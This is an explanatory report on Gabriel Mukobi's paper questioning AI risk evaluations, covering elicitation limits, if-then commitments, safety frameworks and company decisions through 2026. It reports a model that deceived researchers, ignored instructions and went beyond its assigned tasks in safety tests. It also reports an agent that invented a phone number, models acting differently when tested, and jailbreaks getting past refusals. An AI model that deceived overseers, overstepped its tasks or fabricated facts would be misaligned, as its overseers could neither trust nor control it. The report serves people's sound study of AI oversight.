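# Gabriel Mukobi's "Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations"

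## The paper, its author and the practice it questions

*Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* is a 2024 paper by Gabriel Mukobi, a researcher in AI governance. It examines the practice of testing AI systems for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. By 2024 the leading AI companies and several governments had built much of their safety planning around such tests. Mukobi argues that the tests may reduce risk less than their supporters hope, because they cover a limited part of the danger, their results are only weakly linked to decisions, and the practice may itself do harm. The paper also makes recommendations. The writer of this report had no access to the paper's text and relied on a short description of it and on documents that cite it, so the detailed arguments below are other people's unless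 attributed to Mukobi.

Mukobi is a critic from inside the field. At Stanford, Mukobi earned two degrees in computer science and founded a student group, Stanford AI Alignment. In May 2024 Mukobi's web page listed two further positions, research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, and incoming PhD student at Berkeley, and a research focus on evaluating language models, securing them and preventing their misuse. That year Mukobi also joined Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) in writing *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which has 33 authors, and co-wrote a study of safetywashing, the presentation of general gains in capability as progress in safety. Mukobi posts as Gabe M on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, and in one comment there asked the organisers of a training course why they had added a week on evaluations in particular.

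### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. One method is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Another is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. A third is the uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another group attempts it without. In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues distinguish capability, meaning how a model could behave in the real world, from alignment, meaning how it would behave.

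A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. For instance, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tested whether models could assist cyber-attacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out sequences of actions on their own in ways that people might struggle to control (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

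In November 2024 Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who have written critically about how much AI risk evaluations can establish, described the process in four steps. Testers identify a threat, design tasks that stand in for it, and try to get the model to do those tasks, and then somebody acts on the result. Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, was published two months earlier and includes an example detailed enough to follow each step.

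The threat in that example is an AI model that takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. To make this testable, someone has to turn it into a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, and by which steps. In this case, it is a determined person of reasonable talent, with moderate time and money but no relevant training. The AI model is dangerous because many more people could try to make such a weapon with an adviser than without one.

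Testers can't recruit novices, give some of them the model, and count how many produce and release a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Karnofsky lists several. In the one closest to the real task, which is also the most expensive, participants do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people. In another, a human expert plays the role of a future AI model and advises novices over Slack, while a control group works without advice. This doesn't test an AI system, but it can show where in the process advice helps most, and testers can draw questions for later automated tests from the transcripts. The cheapest approach, and the most common in 2024, is to ask the model chemistry and biology questions and compare its answers with what people manage unaided.

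Two years later, the gap between proxy tests and real conditions is still a problem. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and testers should publish that limitation along with their scores.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance on the tasks. It is difficult because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another, with more tools, or after further training on suitable examples. Karnofsky therefore wants skilled researchers with time and resources to do this part. A test can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may have memorised similar problems from its training data. Test designers often try to prevent this by keeping their questions and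 answers off the public web.

### The case for evaluation

The argument that evaluations reduce risk has two steps: tests improve people's understanding of what an AI system could do, and better understanding leads people to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped or taken too late.

Supporters who say that tests improve understanding can point to how little anyone knew beforehand. Governments had few ways to find out what the newest models could do other than asking the companies that made them. Araujo, Fort and Guest found that evaluation ran through all three main functions of the first government AI safety institutes: research, standards and cooperation. They attributed its appeal to its practical use. A test gives officials in different countries something common to talk about, and its result "should lead to predefined actions". Mukobi's doubts about decisions are mostly about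 whether results do lead to such actions.

Some mechanism is needed to turn understanding into precautions, and the best-developed candidate is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution if a model shows a stated capability. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, adds that the developer must delay releasing or further developing the model if the precaution is not ready in time.

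His weapons example shows how much such a promise has to specify. The "if" is a tripwire capability, the ability to advise a malicious person interactively so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so securely that a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release or even keep the model.

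Both parts are necessary because each protection fails in a different way. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem. Even if no user could jailbreak a model, anyone with its weights could still undo the refusal training.

The promise also has to take effect early. Most practical tests are easier than the feared task, so a good score on them does not prove that the model has crossed the tripwire. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof. This would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs.

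The scheme is politically attractive because somebody who expects the dangerous capability next year and somebody who expects it never can agree to the same commitment. The second person expects to do little more than run the tests. The scheme also gives test designers a definite question to answer and helps companies plan. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that its security and other safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. If that account is right, some of the benefit came from the promise, before any test had found anything. Evaluations would then deserve credit for making the promise enforceable, but less credit than they usually get.

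By September 2024 three companies had published policies of this type, known as frontier safety frameworks, which set out which test results call for which safeguards. They differed in how tightly they tied the safeguards to the results. Under OpenAI's, a model with safeguards in place had to score "medium" or lower on the company's risk scale to be released, and "high" or lower to be developed further. Anthropic's tied each capability threshold to a set of security and safety measures. Google DeepMind's listed critical capability levels and a range of possible measures but left the company to match them case by case, though it said it intended to be more specific later. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, had also committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to check whether their models had crossed them. Paskov and colleagues judged that evaluations would likely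 be essential for that check.

Karnofsky says the commitment would reduce risk provided that companies or regulators turned it into workable tests and rules and then kept to it.

### Where the doubts enter

Mukobi's point about limited coverage concerns the link from tests to understanding. Evaluators can't test for a threat that nobody has thought of, and each later step in the workflow rests on its own assumptions. A passed test shows that a model has at least the tested ability, but a failed test doesn't show that the model lacks it, because the testers may have asked badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no test based on observed behaviour can set an upper limit on what a model can do. They allow that tests could settle whether criminals can misuse a model if evaluators were consistently better than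 attackers at eliciting its abilities.

This is awkward for the cheap question-and-answer tests, which are mainly used to reassure. Testers infer from a model's failure on simple biology questions that it would be a poor weapons adviser. That inference is still sensible when the questions are easy and the testers have tried hard to get correct answers. But once models improve enough to pass every easy test, the results give no grounds for reassurance, and testers need the slow and expensive experiments.

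Few people in the field now dispute the asymmetry. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats it as a "commonplace". The disagreement is over what to do about it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that decision-makers should read results as lower bounds and leave conservative safety margins. That is reasonable advice, but decision-makers can't tell from a test result how wide the margin should be.

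Araujo, Fort and Guest report another complaint about coverage. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, think that testing a model in isolation cannot capture its effects across the many settings in which people use it. Better elicitation would not fix this, because the missing information is about hospitals, offices and users.

The doubt about decisions is separate, and it would remain even if the tests were perfect. A company that knows exactly what its model can do may still release it on schedule, because its policy is vague, or because it wrote the policy itself and can rewrite it. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, describes the "usual story", in which companies learn of risks from evaluations and respond, but he does not expect the results to change safeguards or decisions about training and release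 much in practice. He is also unsure that they help governments. This is one observer's expectation, and it can be tested only against the record of what companies and governments did. Barnett and Thiergart think that a test can mark the latest point at which someone must act, and that waiting until then may be dangerous.

One piece of indirect evidence suggests what Mukobi's paper contains on possible harms. Paskov and colleagues propose a European task force to set standards for evaluations, and they list a false sense of security among the ways it could backfire. People may believe that someone is managing the risks, and so become less vigilant or invest less in more promising work. Paskov and colleagues cite two works for this, including Mukobi's paper. Their worry is about standards for evaluations rather than evaluations themselves, but the mechanism is the same. Barnett and Thiergart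 give policymakers a similar warning and want regulation to require further safety measures alongside the tests.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a later forum post, makes a harsher charge. Its targets include Apollo Research and METR, two third-party evaluators, meaning testers who do not work for the model's developer. The post describes evaluation as a go-to project for people who want to prevent human extinction, and one that "ended up helping AI Corporations". Judging that claim requires some idea of what those people would have done otherwise and whether it would have worked better. If evaluation were merely weak, there would be little reason to stop doing it, but the harm might outweigh a small benefit if it also draws away scarce people and calms those who should be worried.

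### Reception

The paper seems to have drawn little response, though the search for responses was incomplete. The search turned up no direct reply from a company, a safety institute or a third-party evaluator. Barnett and Thiergart cite Mukobi's paper as one of four earlier works on the limits of evaluation, in the November 2024 paper that sets out the four steps. Mukobi does not appear to have promoted the paper on LessWrong. A dated list of Mukobi's posts there runs to August 2024 and includes nothing under the paper's title, and the profile showed no newer post in November 2025.

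## Whether tests show how dangerous a model is

A developer that releases a model because it did badly on dangerous-capability tests is inferring that, since evaluators could not get the model to do the proxy tasks, it probably can't do the dangerous ones. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out three assumptions behind this inference: the evaluators considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, the proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous tasks, and the evaluators drew out what the model can do. If any of these is false, a dangerous model can still get a low score.

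### Threat models and proxy tasks

Evaluators can't easily show that a list of threats is complete. For human attackers, they only need to find the routes to harm that the attackers would find. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at this, but are less sure about attackers with a state's resources. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they add that a language model trained on genomic data as well as text might spot biological threats that people miss. A model can also create a new threat without exceeding human skill, because mediocre work can become dangerous when it is cheap to automate on a large scale.

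A model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. For example, evaluators might test whether a model can exploit a memory bug because they expect an intruder to need that skill. A model that fails the test could still get into a network by writing a convincing email to someone with a password. If there is any route the evaluators didn't anticipate, failing the test doesn't show that the model can't do the real task.

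Proxies can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, and two biology experiments suggest how. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which took place in a physical laboratory, access to models reduced the time and number of attempts novices needed for cell culture, but the researchers concluded that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate the effect on laboratory work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual language model. The researchers' explanation is that much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is easier to pick up from a demonstration than from text. Newer models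 may do better than those of mid-2025, but a proxy and a more realistic test can produce different results.

Overstating danger is a safer mistake than understating it, but it leads to unnecessary precautions. It also gives a developer a reason to dismiss a worrying result, once people know that the test can overstate danger. Barnett and Thiergart expect companies to push back in this way, citing the immaturity of evaluation science as a reason not to slow down.

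### Elicitation and the buffer overflow tests

Barnett and Thiergart's example for elicitation concerns buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites neighbouring data. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) generated small programs with such flaws for *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta, and asked models for an input that would change a particular value in memory. A model scored 1 for setting the value correctly and 0.5 for overrunning the buffer without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt attack and defence in this area.

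Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, objected that the test was unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file and had to reply at once with a single string in a fixed format. It could not write out any reasoning or run the program, whereas human researchers form a guess, try it and revise it. Glazunov and Brand therefore reran the tests with Project Naptime, a set of tools that their team had been developing since mid-2023. These tools let a model browse the code, do calculations in Python and watch the program run in a debugger. The system checked each answer automatically, and a model could take up to 16 steps in an attempt.

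With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. The table gives the average scores Glazunov and Brand got for four models, first when they reran the original prompt and then when they used Naptime.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
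| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Barnett and Thiergart say GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws in the original test, which is generous. In the rerun, every success with the original prompt received only partial credit, for an input that happened to be about the right length. The model may not have fully exploited any program under the original conditions.

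The tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. An evaluator who had tried them on that model first might have concluded that tools didn't matter, and then underestimated GPT-4 Turbo. Small changes could matter too. The original prompt never mentioned that the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

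A failed test therefore sets no upper bound on a model's ability. The evaluators could not tell from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 whether it lacked the skill or only a debugger. Testing with better tools answered that question for these programs, but there is no general method for telling when elicitation has reached a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model partly competent at the components of a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt.

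The example is limited evidence about safety decisions. Glazunov and Brand didn't think GPT-4 Turbo was a serious hacker either. The test programs always contained a bug that a command-line input could reach, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look. In a second set of tests, on more advanced memory flaws, they also found an unintended shortcut that inflated the results, and removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. So Bhatt and colleagues' practical conclusion was sound for the models of 2024, even though one of the scores behind it was far too low. It no longer holds, since by 2026 Anthropic had used AI agents to find security vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser so that they could be fixed.

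Elicitation remains a problem with newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), varied how much computation a model could use during a test. They measured it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On 71 hacking tasks, they allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten models' scores were still rising at that limit. Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate the abilities of each generation by more than those of the last.

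A much larger computation budget than usual added about 12 percentage points on a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark and about as little on a medical one. A flat curve is some evidence that more computation wouldn't help, but not that the model couldn't do better with a different setup. In the buffer overflow tests, Glazunov and Brand expected repeated attempts with the original prompt to level off at about 0.50, half of what GPT-4 Turbo achieved with tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI systems, argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a test configuration unless it states how the researchers elicited the performance.

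### Lower bounds and safety margins

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, responds to Barnett and Thiergart with advice about lower bounds and safety margins. It also recommends that companies test each model with and without its safeguards. The score without safeguards indicates a lower bound on the harm someone could do after getting past them.

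Keeping a margin is better than treating a low score as proof of safety, but a case study in the same paper shows that whether a model counts as safe depends on how wide the margin is. The FAR.AI researchers gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions relevant to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. If the highest acceptable score is 60%, the two OpenAI models are too capable to release without strong safeguards, while the other two may be safe even with their weights published. If it is 80%, all four are acceptable. The researchers offer both limits only as illustrations. Still, a developer can't recall published weights if the margin proves too small, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only five points below the 60% limit. In the buffer overflow tests, better elicitation raised a single-attempt score by 66 points.

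Barnett and Thiergart give nearly the same practical advice. They want the thresholds for halting development to be much more conservative than they would be if evaluations were reliable, though they admit that nobody knows exactly how conservative is enough. The remaining disagreement is about whether a margin makes a low score good evidence of safety. It can if evaluators know roughly how large elicitation errors usually are, and studies like that of McFadyen and colleagues could estimate this for particular kinds of task. A margin doesn't help with a threat that nobody tested for, because there is no score to add it to.

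### Forecasting the next model

Developers also want warning before they build a dangerous model, since someone could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company. They therefore look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Karnofsky's buffer depends on these early signs, because the developer acts when tests suggest that a tripwire is near.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this kind of forecast. Three are the familiar ones about threats, proxies and elicitation, applied to a model that doesn't exist yet. The other four are that the dangerous capability requires the precursor, that the gap between them is wide enough to notice, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that they can use this information to predict accurately.

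The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability matters most, because without it there is no time to act. Its size is usually expressed in compute, the amount of computation used in training. Suppose a developer runs its tests each time training compute has grown fourfold. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after one round of tests, and nobody sees it until the next. For the developer to have safeguards ready in time, the dangerous capability must require more than four times as much compute as the precursor, plus whatever the developer uses while preparing them. More frequent testing helps when the gap is narrow, but not when there is no gap, for example because one underlying improvement produces both capabilities at once.

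Training compute can also be the wrong measure for deciding when to retest a model. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute, and better tools can improve a model after training. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 without additional training. A developer that retested only after training compute increased would have had no reason to test it again.

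Some capabilities arrive in a predictable order. Barnett and Thiergart expect a model to manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. The results of McFadyen and colleagues also fit a rough progression, since the tasks that only newer models could solve tended to be harder. But developers can't tell from a rough order how wide the next gap will be. Barnett and Thiergart claim that nobody has a method for ruling out capabilities that arrive without warning, though they don't show that this usually happens. They also say that in 2024 evaluators had no record of successful forecasts. Evaluators could build such a record over time, although there may not be many generations of models left before one is dangerous.

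### Misuse by people and harm by autonomous systems

Barnett and Thiergart think all of these assumptions are easier to defend when the danger is a person misusing a model. Evaluators then only have to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. They can also have advantages, such as using a version of the model without safety training or training it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access. The developer can run the tests after training and before release, and so can catch even a capability that appears suddenly before it reaches an attacker.

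These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. "Easier to defend" also doesn't mean that current practice is adequate. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or underestimate what models can do.

When a system causes harm on its own, there is no human attacker to compare against. Evaluators would have to bring out close to the full extent of the model's abilities, because it might use ones they failed to find. It might also cause harm in a way no person would, without needing the skill that a proxy task measures. Further training can bring out abilities that people can supply examples of, such as exploiting known kinds of security flaw, but nobody can supply examples of a kind of flaw that no human has discovered. Testing before release may also come too late, since a model could do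 damage during training or while the company uses it internally.

To judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators would need to know what it can do and also how it would tend to use its abilities in unfamiliar situations. Barnett and Thiergart see no reliable way to measure those tendencies. The FAR.AI paper concedes that its proposal mainly concerns misuse and does not address models whose own aims are the problem.

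The argument is hardest to check for highly capable autonomous systems. If criminals use a model to do something its evaluators thought impossible, evaluators can see the failure and learn from it. No comparable record exists for these systems, so the case against relying on tests of them rests on what evaluators cannot rule out. How much weight that case deserves depends on how likely one thinks such systems are.

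### Testing a model and using it

Knowing exactly what a model can do would still leave much of its danger unmeasured. Safety engineers define risk by how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, and capability tests measure neither directly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say there is still little guidance on how to combine test results with the other information that a risk estimate needs. They cite Mukobi, as well as Barnett and Thiergart, on how hard it is to connect measured capabilities to real-world harm.

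Some of the missing information is about the software around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Software that broke up the structure of a request also made models less safe, by amounts that varied widely among the six models in the study. Tests of a bare model may therefore be weak evidence of how safe the same model is when working as an agent. Evaluators could reduce this error by testing the whole product. They can do less about what happens after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that people change their behaviour in response to a system and find new uses for it.

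In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. They say that reliable testing before release has become harder. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable versions. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

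These medical and conversational errors show that two models with similar scores can differ in how much harm they cause, and that the difference may appear only once the models are in use. The errors are not catastrophes, however, and they don't show that tests for weapons or hacking skills are equally unreliable.

One response is to test models on long tasks in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate ability when developers train models on similar tasks, and understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a security check meant to block bots. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it couldn't locate some credentials it had stored. It also invented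 a phone number for Apple's review process, which a test of coding skill alone would probably not have uncovered. The experiment cost about $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues describe such tests as a way to find the upper bound of what agents can do, but in Barnett and Thiergart's terms the result is a lower bound, because a better-equipped agent might do more. Kapoor and colleagues reported a single run, so the result doesn't indicate how often an agent would succeed.

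## What companies and governments have done with the results

In 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model after internal tests, and Anthropic twice held models back. These decisions don't fit the 2025 forecast of Zach Stein-Perlman, who did not expect evaluation results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much. But companies have kept the freedom to ignore such results, and in 2026 Anthropic also withdrew its best-known promise to act on them.

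### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it.

After the tests, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. It applied them and said it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic called this a precaution that its policy allowed, but its own summary of the rule seems to require the protections when the need for them is undetermined.

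Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor requests and replies and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are so large, copying them under this limit would take time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. The safeguards against misuse were meant to stop extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not try to block commonly available single facts or every jailbreak.

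Under Anthropic's rule, doubt about a model's safety was enough to require extra safeguards, which is sensible when a low score can't prove that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The tests of Opus 4 were only part of the reason for the safeguards, though, because the promise and a forecast had already led Anthropic to start work on them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to start putting them in place when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected that a later one might.

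### Releases that companies limited or cancelled in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI said that internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, Axios (2026) reported in *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's framework uses that label for a model that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In response, the company slowed the release, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

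Within a month OpenAI had classed Astra as its first "critical" model and begun to release it. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and said the company was monitoring high-risk users more closely. The protection this gives depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before the monitoring catches them.

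OpenAI's 2024 limit for release, a score of "medium", applied to models with their safeguards in place, whereas Astra's label describes what the model can do. So although the 2024 limit sounds stricter, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has relaxed its standard.

Later in September OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told the Journal that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). This is the best example of test results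 changing a decision, because the company gave up a planned launch. But the tests concerned how the model tended to behave, so the case is weaker support for evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing a large increase in capabilities, and instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That use suggests that hacking was the main worry. If it was, Anthropic acted on a result without having promised to, because the policy it had published in February did not include hacking among its capability thresholds. *Behold Mythos!* describes two successors that Anthropic was offering by June, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for paying customers.

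Google also held back its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model. This time the safeguards fell short. Anthropic found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also limited employees' use of the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could continue if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

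### Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is a natural place to look for a link between tests and decisions, because whoever writes one has to explain what the test results imply.

Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and it concluded from proxy tasks that Gemini lacked at least one.

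Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. They also read DeepMind's safety framework and the document it published about Gemini 2.5, but they still could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as exploratory research (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

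DeepMind's safety case would also have been hard to base a decision on. It did not define "severe harm". DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but not whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. That was an accident, but it shows how much damage a single change can do when ordinary checks fail.

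The reviewers also asked how long a reassuring test result would remain valid. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the corresponding danger level. But some of the tested abilities, including awareness of its situation, make a model more useful, so DeepMind has reason to improve them before then.

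The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and relied mostly on public documents, so they found only that outsiders could not see a link to the decision. A link may still have existed inside the company. They praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument, and a link would be even harder to trace at a company that publishes less.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy's central commitment, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

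Part of the reason was that the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case for action.

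Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of the later safeguards. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". More broadly, it argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It dropped the promise before a test result had forced it to either pause or break the promise.

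The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

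Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, who point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, already thought a pause was unlikely. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This incentive matters most when results are ambiguous, since the company that has to pay for the precautions also interprets the tests.

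Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

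A board member quoted by Semafor contrasted the new approach with being tied to the mast, as Odysseus was when he sailed past the Sirens. The comparison fits because an if-then commitment is most useful when a company would rather not keep it. Anthropic's delay in November shows that it can still act on bad results, but in most circumstances doing so is now voluntary. Anthropic also keeps changing the terms, and lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

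### What the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's policy had been one of the more demanding. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. About two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

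They also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it copied the best practice among its competitors on each criterion. The table breaks this score down by type of commitment.

| Type of commitment | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

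The second row matters most for how tests affect decisions, because it covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurements require which safeguards. The combined best practices of all 12 companies score only 39% there. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

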